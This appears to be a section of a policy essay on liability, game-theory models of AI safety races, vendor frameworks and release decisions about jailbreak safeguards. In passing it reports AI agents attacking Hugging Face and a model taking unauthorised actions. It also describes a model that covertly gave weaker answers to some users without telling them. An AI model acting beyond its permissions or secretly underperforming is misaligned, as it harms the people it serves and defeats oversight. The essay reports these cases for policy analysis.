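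He therefore wants lawmakers to add duties that apply before anyone is hurt, with independent experts checking that developers investigate their risks properly. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but he now thinks that dangerous capabilities are emerging too quickly to rely on it. Legislatures could also allow extra damages against a developer that failed to look for harm, disclose it or hire outside evaluators. Mandatory testing, which the EU already requires for the most capable models, reduces the temptation not to look for harm more directly, because the law obliges the vendor to create and keep a record.

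Some proposals would reduce vendors' liability instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, an Illinois bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against it, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI backed away from the bill after public criticism. A limit on liability might make vendors less afraid to record the flaws they find, but it would give them less reason to fix them. Legislators who want such a limit could reserve it for vendors that let outsiders test their safeguards, publish the results and repair serious jailbreaks by a deadline.

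## Economic models of competition over safeguards

A vendor that delays a release to strengthen its safeguards may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. The threat of a lawsuit makes the delay more attractive, but the vendor must also guess what its rivals will do. Economists study such choices with game theory, the analysis of how parties act when each one's results depend on what the others do. Most of their work on AI concerns races to build extremely powerful systems that could cause a catastrophe, so it applies only partly to jailbreaks.

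### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first advanced AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

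A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, they all choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

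s = μ / (e·n),

and if the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. Twice as many teams therefore means half as much safety. Cutting a corner still brings the same gain, but each team has less to lose, because it is less likely to be the one whose system fails.

The table applies their formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2, so capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

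| Teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because teams can tell when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, so close races are dangerous. If teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters enough, adding teams makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win, so a larger field doesn't always increase the risk. Lower enmity always reduces it. With three teams, halving enmity lowers the risks in the table to 0%, 25% and 32%.

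These results depend heavily on two assumptions: that the winner takes everything and that every precaution slows a team down. Neither fits jailbreaks very well. Several vendors sell AI models in the same market, and Anthropic's probe-based classifiers take little compute to run, although developing them took time. In another respect, the race model is too optimistic about the incentive to be careful, because it assumes that a disaster leaves the winning team with nothing, whereas a vendor whose AI model helps a fraudster may lose very little.

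### Dividing a budget between safety and performance

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a competition in which each developer divides its computing power between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. Safety can become harder to achieve as performance rises, and the parameter θ measures how much harder.

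In one example, performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. If a developer doubles both amounts, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). They fall by 29% if θ is 2 and rise by 19% if θ is 0.5. Cheaper computing therefore makes identical competitors less safe if θ is above 1 and safer if θ is below 1.

For jailbreaks, θ could plausibly be above or below 1. A stronger AI model can power a better classifier, but it may also understand disguised requests that a classifier that is cheap to run would miss.

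*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain number, the companies race even though the risk of disaster makes the expected value of success negative.

### Two vendors and a release date

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies the choice between releasing now and testing first, which is closer to the decision vendors face. The following game is a similar but simplified example with invented numbers. Two vendors have equally capable AI models, and each can release its model now or spend three months hardening it against jailbreaks.

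- Customers are worth $100 million in profit. Vendors that release at the same time get $50 million each. If one goes first, it gets $70 million and the other $30 million, because some customers never switch.
- If either AI model goes on sale unhardened, attackers use it to do $100 million of harm to outsiders. If both do, each accounts for half of that harm. Hardening stops the attacks.
- Each vendor has to pay for 10% of the harm done with its own AI model.

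The vendors' profits, in millions of dollars, are:

| | B hardens first | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A hardens first | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 60 |
| A rushes | A 60, B 30 | A 45, B 45 |

A earns more by rushing, whatever B does. It earns $60 million instead of $50 million if B waits, and $45 million instead of $30 million if B rushes. B is in the same position, so both rush. Each then earns $5 million less than if both had waited, and outsiders bear $90 million of harm. If only A waited, it would give up $15 million without preventing any harm, because the attackers would use B's model.

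Higher liability changes the outcome:

| Share of harm the vendor pays | Profit from rushing if the rival waits (waiting earns 50) | Profit from rushing if the rival rushes (waiting earns 30) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 45 | Both rush |
| 30% | 40 | 35 | Both rush or both wait |
| 50% | 20 | 25 | Both wait |

At 30%, each vendor does what it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues find the same pattern and attribute the bad outcome to "fear of missing out". If both vendors rush, they share the loss that one would bear in full by rushing alone.

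They also calculate how high liability should be. Making vendors pay for all the harm could delay useful products too long, because customers benefit from AI models in ways that vendors can't charge for. Their formula divides the harm by 1 + C, where C is the customers' benefit per dollar of profit. If C is 2, vendors should pay a third of the harm. In the invented game, rushing is still a possible outcome at that level, so liability that is right for a single vendor may be too low to stop two competitors from racing.

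A rule that bars both vendors from releasing an AI model until it passes a set test solves the problem directly. Both wait and earn $50 million, so even at 10% liability both should favour a rule that neither would follow alone. A promise to wait wouldn't be enough, because a vendor could earn another $10 million by breaking it while its rival kept it.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi 2026), a preliminary paper, argues that rules should require a result rather than a delay. Suppose competition leads two vendors to release after ten months' work, and a new law makes them wait three months after declaring an AI model finished. To keep their places in the market, both declare their models finished after seven months. The public gets less developed products on the same date. This assumes that vendors can't improve the product while they wait, but with a hosted model they could keep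 improving the classifiers unless the law prevented it.

Customers can also remove vendors' incentive to rush. If customers were wary enough of unhardened AI models that going first brought in only $54 million, compared with $46 million for the rival, both vendors would wait even at 10% liability.

But customers mainly pay for protection from harm to themselves. The email firm has good reason to pay for resistance to planted text, because its own customers could lose their invoices. It has much less reason to pay for resistance to questions about nerve agents, and false positives might lead it to choose a laxer vendor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may have too little incentive to prevent harm to third parties.

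Vendors may invest too little in safety even when their customers care about it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one vendor that supplies several competing deployers, who bear the cost of everyday failures such as bad advice. The deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The vendor may invest too little because it has to bargain over its fees, and so recovers only part of what its work is worth. If $10 million of extra training saved deployers $16 million but raised the vendor's fees by only $8 million, the vendor wouldn't pay for it. In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum standard raises investment, though a very strict one might drive the vendor out of the market.

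Competition can also make vendors too slow to release models. Choi and colleagues show that if AI models share the same weaknesses and testing is poor at finding them, each vendor may wait for the other to release first and reveal what goes wrong. Since many attacks work on several vendors' models, jailbreaks could lead vendors to delay releases in the same way.

### Restraint with and without a rule

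Real vendors can watch each other and change course, unlike the players in a one-off game. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any moment. When the leading company's AI gets too far ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies race if the risk is low, but self-interest alone makes the leader hold back if the risk is high enough. For risks in between, either outcome is possible.

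Here secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to what others do. Vendors can respond, which is a reason to make them disclose what their unreleased AI models can do.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. If a disaster would be equally bad whoever caused it, it doesn't affect the choice between going first and letting the rival go first. The disagreement seems to depend on whether holding back lowers the risk, which it won't if the rival goes ahead anyway. In either case, shared danger is a better reason for restraint when the risk is biological weapons than when it is fraud, which rarely threatens a vendor's business, let alone its rival's.

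*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares restraint by one company with a rule that applies to all. In an illustrative scenario, three companies race through the last stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable lengthens this stage to 69 months and reduces the risk to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost.

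Gan also considers making every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, without limiting its speed, but this reduces the risk only to 53.6%. Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit. These conclusions are a weak argument against rules on jailbreak safeguards, however, because the catastrophe in Gan's scenario is a loss of control, not misuse by a customer.

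### Attackers who can switch

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one AI model will probably try several others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest models attackers can access. If two AI models give equally good help, raising the cost of jailbreaking one from $14,000 to $100,000 makes no difference to an attacker who can jailbreak the other for $58.

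A common rule can be worthwhile even when the same measure by one vendor isn't, because attackers stopped by one AI model may get the same help from another. Suppose attackers use each of two similar models, A and B, to do $50 million of harm a year, and hardening either would stop its attackers and cost its vendor $20 million. If only A is hardened and nine in ten of its attackers switch to B, the $20 million prevents only $5 million of harm. If both are hardened and attackers have nowhere else to go, the vendors spend $40 million and prevent $100 million of harm.

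Liability partly corrects this. A no longer pays for the $45 million of harm that moves to B, and B now has more reason to harden its own AI model.

The argument fails when the best-defended AI model is also clearly the most capable. An attacker will choose the model whose help is worth the most to him after subtracting the cost of the jailbreak. Suppose the stronger model's help is worth $50,000 to him and its jailbreak costs $14,000, while the weaker model's help is worth $10,000 and its jailbreak costs $58. He attacks the stronger model, because he gains $36,000 from it and only $9,942 from the weaker one. If hardening raises the cost of the stronger model's jailbreak above $40,058, he does better with the weaker model and gets much less useful help, so the hardening has protected the public even though he still attacks. This protection shrinks as rivals catch up, and it could largely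 disappear when someone releases an equally capable open-weight model.

Switching AI models also takes time, and some attackers will give up or attract attention before they find a weak one. In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker doesn't choose the model. Someone who wants the invoices of the email firm's customers has to get past whichever model the firm uses. He may look for easier victims elsewhere, but the firm's customers are still safer, and the firm can pay the vendor more for that protection.

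Choi and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, public support for open-weight AI, which would reduce the advantage of releasing first and so the temptation to rush. But because attackers can switch between models, this support would also help them by providing more models whose safeguards they can remove.

### Applying the models to actual companies

All these results depend on quantities that nobody has measured well. In the release game, both vendors rush if the expected liability for rushing alone is below $20 million, and both wait if it is above $40 million. An outsider can't tell which range applies to a real vendor without knowing how much the vendor expects to gain by releasing first and how much it expects to lose from jailbreaks.

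Realistic-looking numbers in a model aren't evidence that companies behave as the model assumes. Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would put half of their computing power into capability research, and took the 75% risk from another group's scenario, so the calculation shows only what would follow if companies behaved this way.

The modeled choices are also too simple. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out how much companies invest in safety, and their two firms are identical. Real vendors can release early with strict classifiers and relax them later, as Anthropic did with biology on Fable 5, or repair a hosted model while people are using it. Both options reduce the harm from an early release, though strict classifiers give customers more false positives.

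Experiments suggest that a company's position in the race also affects its safety choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a two-player game in which unsafe development always earns more in the current round, but repeated unsafe choices increase the risk of losing everything at the end. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's previous choices. Economic models that treat vendors as identical miss the effect of being behind. But volunteers in an experiment don't have investors, safety teams or lawyers, so their choices are weak evidence of what a vendor's board would do.

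A vendor's release date is hard to interpret. A vendor that releases quickly may fear its rivals, or it may believe that its safeguards are good enough. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the vendor's internal test results and what its executives wrote about competitors before the release.

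## What companies' release decisions show about competition

Vendors rarely publish what their executives write about competitors, but some have published rules for what they will do if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. These rules show how much freedom the vendors have kept, and several recent releases and delays give some idea of how they use it.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

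OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the risks of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. The company promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

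A section on "marginal risk" lets OpenAI lower these safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering them won't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

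The last condition is better than it looks, because it lets vendors weaken their protections towards the level of the weakest competitor but not below it. If two vendors both have this clause, and one blocks 99% of attacks while the other blocks 95%, the first could relax to 96%, but the second couldn't relax at all because it is already less protective.

If the rival's model is open-weight, the condition that OpenAI's safeguards be more protective is almost worthless, since anyone can remove that model's safeguards and nearly any filter is more protective than none. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet. Suppose an open-weight model helps 90% of attackers, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of those who try its model. If an attacker's success with one model is independent of their success with the other, 90.1% of attackers get help from at least one (1 − 0.10 × 0.99).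 If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until they stop only half, the figure rises to 95%. OpenAI could plausibly call an increase of about five percentage points small, although without the rival the same change would have raised the figure from 1% to 50%.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor they weigh is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. None of the clause's conditions applies to this step, so a rival's careless release could lower OpenAI's standard without any announcement.

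The clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the new version, argues that the framework commits OpenAI to little anyway, because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. The wording may soon change, since OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework.

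### What other vendors have written

The 2023 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards couldn't keep up. In February 2026 Anthropic scaled back core safety commitments, citing competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation, according to the headline in TBPN Digest (2026). If the headline is a fair summary, this is unusually direct evidence of the effect of competition, because the company itself gave it as a reason. However, Anthropic was explaining its own retreat, and it is easier for a company to blame rivals than to admit that a promise was too burdensome.

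Other vendors include the comparison with rivals in their definition of a dangerous model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists members' thresholds for cyberattacks. Amazon's threshold applies to a model that helps attackers materially "beyond other publicly available research or tools". If a competitor has already released an equally capable model, a new Amazon model might never reach the threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm", which could have the same effect. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework stated more explicitly that the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

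Meta's threshold depends instead on what defenders can do. One version covers a model that can find and exploit critical unknown flaws in well-protected software "before defenders can find and patch them", so the same model counts as less dangerous as defenders get better tools. Anthropic's threshold in the same list is not defined relative to other models.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) considered Meta's framework relatively comprehensive but thought it required action too late. xAI had set numerical thresholds without specifying what it would do if a model crossed one. A vendor with a rule like that doesn't need a clause about rivals, because it has promised little that competition could force it to give up.

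These details matter more now that California requires large vendors to publish frameworks and follow them. If a vendor's published framework includes a clause on rivals, the vendor can lower its safeguards as the clause allows and still comply with the law.

### Six decisions

Written rules don't establish why a vendor released a particular model. A company's announcement gives the reason it wants the public to hear. Anonymous sources may know more but have their own interests. A lawsuit presents one side's case, and two events in the same week may be unrelated.

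| Decision | Safeguards and testing | Position of rivals | Main evidence | Role of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-4o, May 2024 | Adequacy of testing disputed | Google's developer conference opens the next day | Court allegations, timing | Probably affected the date; effect on testing unproven |
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Too dangerous for general release, in Anthropic's view | Several rivals get access to it | Company statements | Didn't prevent restraint |
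| Anthropic releases Fable 5, June 2026 | Very strict classifiers, thousands of hours of testing | Behind, by Anthropic's account | Company statements, timing, leaks | Plausible reason for not waiting longer |
| OpenAI slows Astra, August 2026 | New training, monitoring and limits on access | Anthropic already sells Fable 5 | Published policy, company statements | Didn't prevent a delay of several weeks |
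| xAI releases Grok 4.5, 2026 | 63 of 1,000 random attacks were universal jailbreaks | Two vendors had much stronger safeguards | Outside tests | Unknown |
| Anthropic delays training and holds releases, November 2026 | Misuse filters and security not yet good enough, in its view | US rivals a few months away at most | Company statements | Apparently shortened one precaution, but didn't prevent the delay |

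### GPT-4o and the date of a launch

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Raine family alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI rushed the safety testing, which OpenAI denies.

The launch date suggests that OpenAI had Google in mind, since companies often time announcements to draw attention away from a rival. But OpenAI could have finished its tests and then chosen the most useful day, so the date doesn't show that it cut the testing short. To show that, the family would need the original test schedule and evidence that someone shortened it when the launch date changed.

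The pace of releases has influenced how OpenAI tests its models. The company said it revised its framework in 2025 partly because more frequent releases required tests that could keep up. It now relies first on automated tests and adds slower expert studies when its advisers want more evidence. The framework sets no minimum testing time.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public, partly because it considered the model too dangerous, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. According to AllMind's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, Mythos found thousands of serious software flaws in the company's tests, 99% of which nobody had yet repaired. It also produced a working attack on the Firefox browser 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the previous model.

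About 50 organisations got access, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three develop competing models, though they also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. A company concerned only with keeping its lead would probably not have shared its best model with them. The unrepaired flaws also gave Anthropic a good safety reason to wait, though that reason would weaken as defenders fixed the flaws.

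Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, saying that new safeguards now made the release safe enough. The company says that in the month before the launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. The release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

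Anthropic may have wanted an impressive product to show investors, but the timing of the filing isn't good evidence of that. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company's June 4 call for AI developers to slow down or pause also came days after the filing. The same filing could explain both that call and a major release five days later, so it isn't good evidence of the motive for either.

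The false positives are more informative. Anthropic knew that the filters would block many harmless requests, and its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Goldman that the company wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could". Within two months Anthropic had a biology classifier that sent far fewer questions to the weaker model. It could have waited for that classifier but released the model with a cruder one. The early release therefore seems to have inconvenienced biologists and programmers more than it reduced safety. This doesn't prove that Anthropic feared a rival, since a company with no competitors would also want revenue sooner. Penn said Fable 5 was 10 to 20 points ahead of other leading models, so Anthropic wasn't trying to catch up.

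One of Fable 5's restrictions could have directly hurt competitors. When the model detected requests for help with advanced AI development, it gave deliberately weaker answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic and defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. Critics noted that Anthropic could still use the full model for its own research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

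Anthropic apologised within about a day and made the restriction visible. The episode shows that users can change a vendor's mind quickly, but only if they know about the problem. This restriction was described in a paragraph of a 319-page system card. A duty to tell users when a safeguard has changed or blocked an answer would be a small burden on vendors and would make it harder for them to use safeguards against rivals.

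### Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a vendor applying its own written rule. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported the news the same day in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but OpenAI had given Axios the story, so the report doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's reasons.

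During the delay, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 throughout this period, so competition didn't stop OpenAI from slowing down.

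OpenAI also had reasons to slow down that were unrelated to Astra's rating. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and some of the new controls were a direct response to that attack. The government had also taken a rival's model off the market in June. OpenAI's statements don't make clear whether the framework alone would have caused the same delay.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical cyber model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the model that rating on September 1 and, in the same post, declared its safeguards sufficient for release. In the weeks before, when the rating was only a possibility, smaller-scale work had continued under stricter controls. Adopting those controls early was more cautious than waiting for certainty, but it also meant that OpenAI never announced a Critical model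 without also announcing safeguards it considered sufficient.

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't include the effect of classifiers that screen the model from outside. OpenAI published the results while its own testers were still carrying out a new round of attacks. It warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

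The launch later in September therefore resembled Fable 5's. Both companies released a very capable model with broad restrictions and planned to loosen them afterwards. That is a reasonable compromise for a hosted model, but it wouldn't work for open weights.

OpenAI did not cite the clause on rivals in any of its three announcements about Astra's safeguards. Using it openly would have been awkward, because the company would have had to name a competitor and prove that the competitor was less careful.

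### Grok 4.5 and the pull of open weights

FAR.AI's July tests leave little doubt that xAI released Grok 4.5 with weaker safeguards than Anthropic and OpenAI had by then. xAI may have been in a hurry, or it may have considered the safeguards unimportant, but neither the tests nor xAI's published framework shows which.

Being behind in the race doesn't fully explain how companies handle safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth, although both were competing with the same leaders. This suggests that management also makes a difference. The index covers governance and openness as well as jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how hard a model is to attack. Mistral, based in the EU, came last despite the EU's strict rules.

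Open-weight models put a different kind of pressure on careful vendors. In June, Anthropic could argue that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, found the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable. As open-weight models improve, vendors will be able to make that argument about more and more dangerous tasks.

The time before an open-weight model catches up still matters. If a vendor's safeguards keep a new ability from criminals for six months, software companies have six months to repair the flaws it would have exposed. Anthropic's decision to give defenders early access to Mythos Preview depended on such a delay. Delay helps much less against dangers that nobody can fix, such as knowledge of how to make a toxin.

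### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures, only the second of which was chiefly about jailbreaks. Some news reports treated them as one. First, Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Second, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models until its filters against misuse improved.

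*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". He reasoned that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or about 12% to 23% of the lead over Chinese companies. But Anthropic would lose that much of its lead only if rivals keep going at full speed and its researchers can't make up the time.

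Anthropic could also wait more easily because it had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier. In September, Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first proposed an industry-wide slowdown. A slowdown that binds everyone benefits the leader by preserving its lead. This is a reason to be suspicious of the September proposal, but not of a delay that Anthropic imposed only on itself.

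Pressure from inside and outside the company may have mattered as much as rivals did. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from building models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The expense of that move makes it less likely that the company only wanted to improve its reputation.

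The best evidence about competition comes from another precaution in the same announcement. Amodei wants the law to make all companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. It may simply want to test the idea with a shorter wait first, but the difference is what one would expect if competition discouraged a vendor from adopting the longer wait alone. The waiting period concerns AI research inside the company, so it doesn't measure how much competition weakens defences against jailbreaks.

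A model withheld from customers can also help its vendor compete. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had a stronger model, called Model 2, which it used heavily for programming and producing data but had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Withholding a model greatly reduces misuse because outsiders can't access it to jailbreak it. The vendor still keeps most of the model's value for its own research, so it gives up less than it appears to from outside.

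Amodei (2026) maintains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees only in part in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses something by doing so, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes circumstances force its decision. The cases here fit Mowshowitz's description better than they fit a company that always puts safety first or one that cares only about winning.

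### Commercial reasons for and against strong safeguards

Competition can favour strong safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of AI for defending computer systems as a critical source of revenue. A vendor that wants banks and governments to trust it with this work needs to avoid a reputation for helping criminals. Restricting the most powerful functions to approved customers also makes that access more valuable, which gives the vendor a commercial reason to block everyone else, including honest researchers who can't get approval.

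Safety can also help a vendor recruit. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies whose offers they declined. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. His account is plausible, and this pressure might spread a method such as better classifiers. However, he gives no figures, and candidates who want a job at Anthropic have an incentive to praise its safety record.

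Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the November delay. This is weak evidence that investors value caution, because rumours about a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated all weekend and might have been why investors bought the shares.

False positives are the strongest commercial argument against strict safeguards. At Fable 5's launch, even Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". If false positives keep interrupting a programmer's work, they can switch to another vendor within minutes, whereas most of the people the safeguards protect aren't customers.

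The threat of suspension creates the opposite incentive. Fable 5 went offline in June, which frustrated the cybersecurity and technology industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Passing a government review didn't protect Anthropic from suspension. Agencies in the same department that issued the order had tested and approved the model days before its release, according to people close to the matter quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

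To see what the threat of suspension can and can't achieve, suppose a new model earns $10 million a day and there is a 10% chance that a jailbreak will lead to an 18-day suspension.

| Option | Cost | Expected suspension losses avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a month to improve the safeguards, reducing the chance to 2% | $300 million in sales | $14.4 million |
| Release now with stricter filters, reducing the chance to 4% | $5 million in sales lost to false positives | $10.8 million |

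On these figures, the vendor should release now with strict filters, which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI did. Waiting would be more profitable only if a suspension drove customers away permanently or if the month's sales were postponed rather than lost. Fear of suspension can therefore explain strict filters at launch more easily than it explains long delays.

### What vendors can agree on

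Vendors already coordinate on some safety matters. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes a consensus on two main cyber dangers: models that give unskilled people significant help with sophisticated attacks, and models that can carry out a whole attack by themselves. But the Forum's members haven't agreed on what "significant" means, so two companies could test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions. OpenAI has promised to work with other leading developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and it is helping to develop a common rating system for jailbreaks.

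Companies have coordinated less on speed. Anthropic, like OpenAI, paused some training in the summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents, in one of which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The companies have since worked together on a public letter about "pacing" AI development. But each pause followed an incident or a worrying test result at the company that paused, so the pauses aren't evidence that vendors had agreed to slow down together.

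A shared promise is of little use if nobody can check it, so Amodei proposes having outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this in September and has begun doing it. An evaluator could confirm, for example, that a rival had delayed a release to repair its classifiers and not because of server trouble. That would make it easier for a careful vendor to delay its own release.

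Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main difficulty is probably antitrust law, which in the United States forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually tolerate common technical standards but are much harsher on agreements to fix prices or limit output. A promise by several vendors to release nothing new for six months could look like an agreement to limit output.

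Good intentions may not be a defence for companies that agree to limit competition. A society of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous.

The risk depends on what the vendors agree to do. This is a rough ranking, not a legal opinion:

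| Agreement | Effect on customers | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tell each other about new jailbreaks | Safer models, with no loss of choice | Low |
| Use the same scale for severity | Easier comparisons between vendors | Low if any vendor can use it |
| Require the same test before release | Safer models, but small vendors may be unable to afford the test | Moderate |
| Delay releases together | Fewer new products for a time | High |

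The first two would help a lot against jailbreaks and require no agreement about prices, products or release dates. A joint test is also defensible if the vendors publish it, let outsiders help write it and don't use it to exclude open-weight developers who could meet it in another way.

A law that requires each vendor to pass a test avoids most of the problem, because the vendors aren't making an agreement with one another. Anthropic has asked for rules of this kind that apply equally to all leading developers. In the meantime, companies with a specific plan can ask the US Department of Justice whether it currently intends to challenge the plan.
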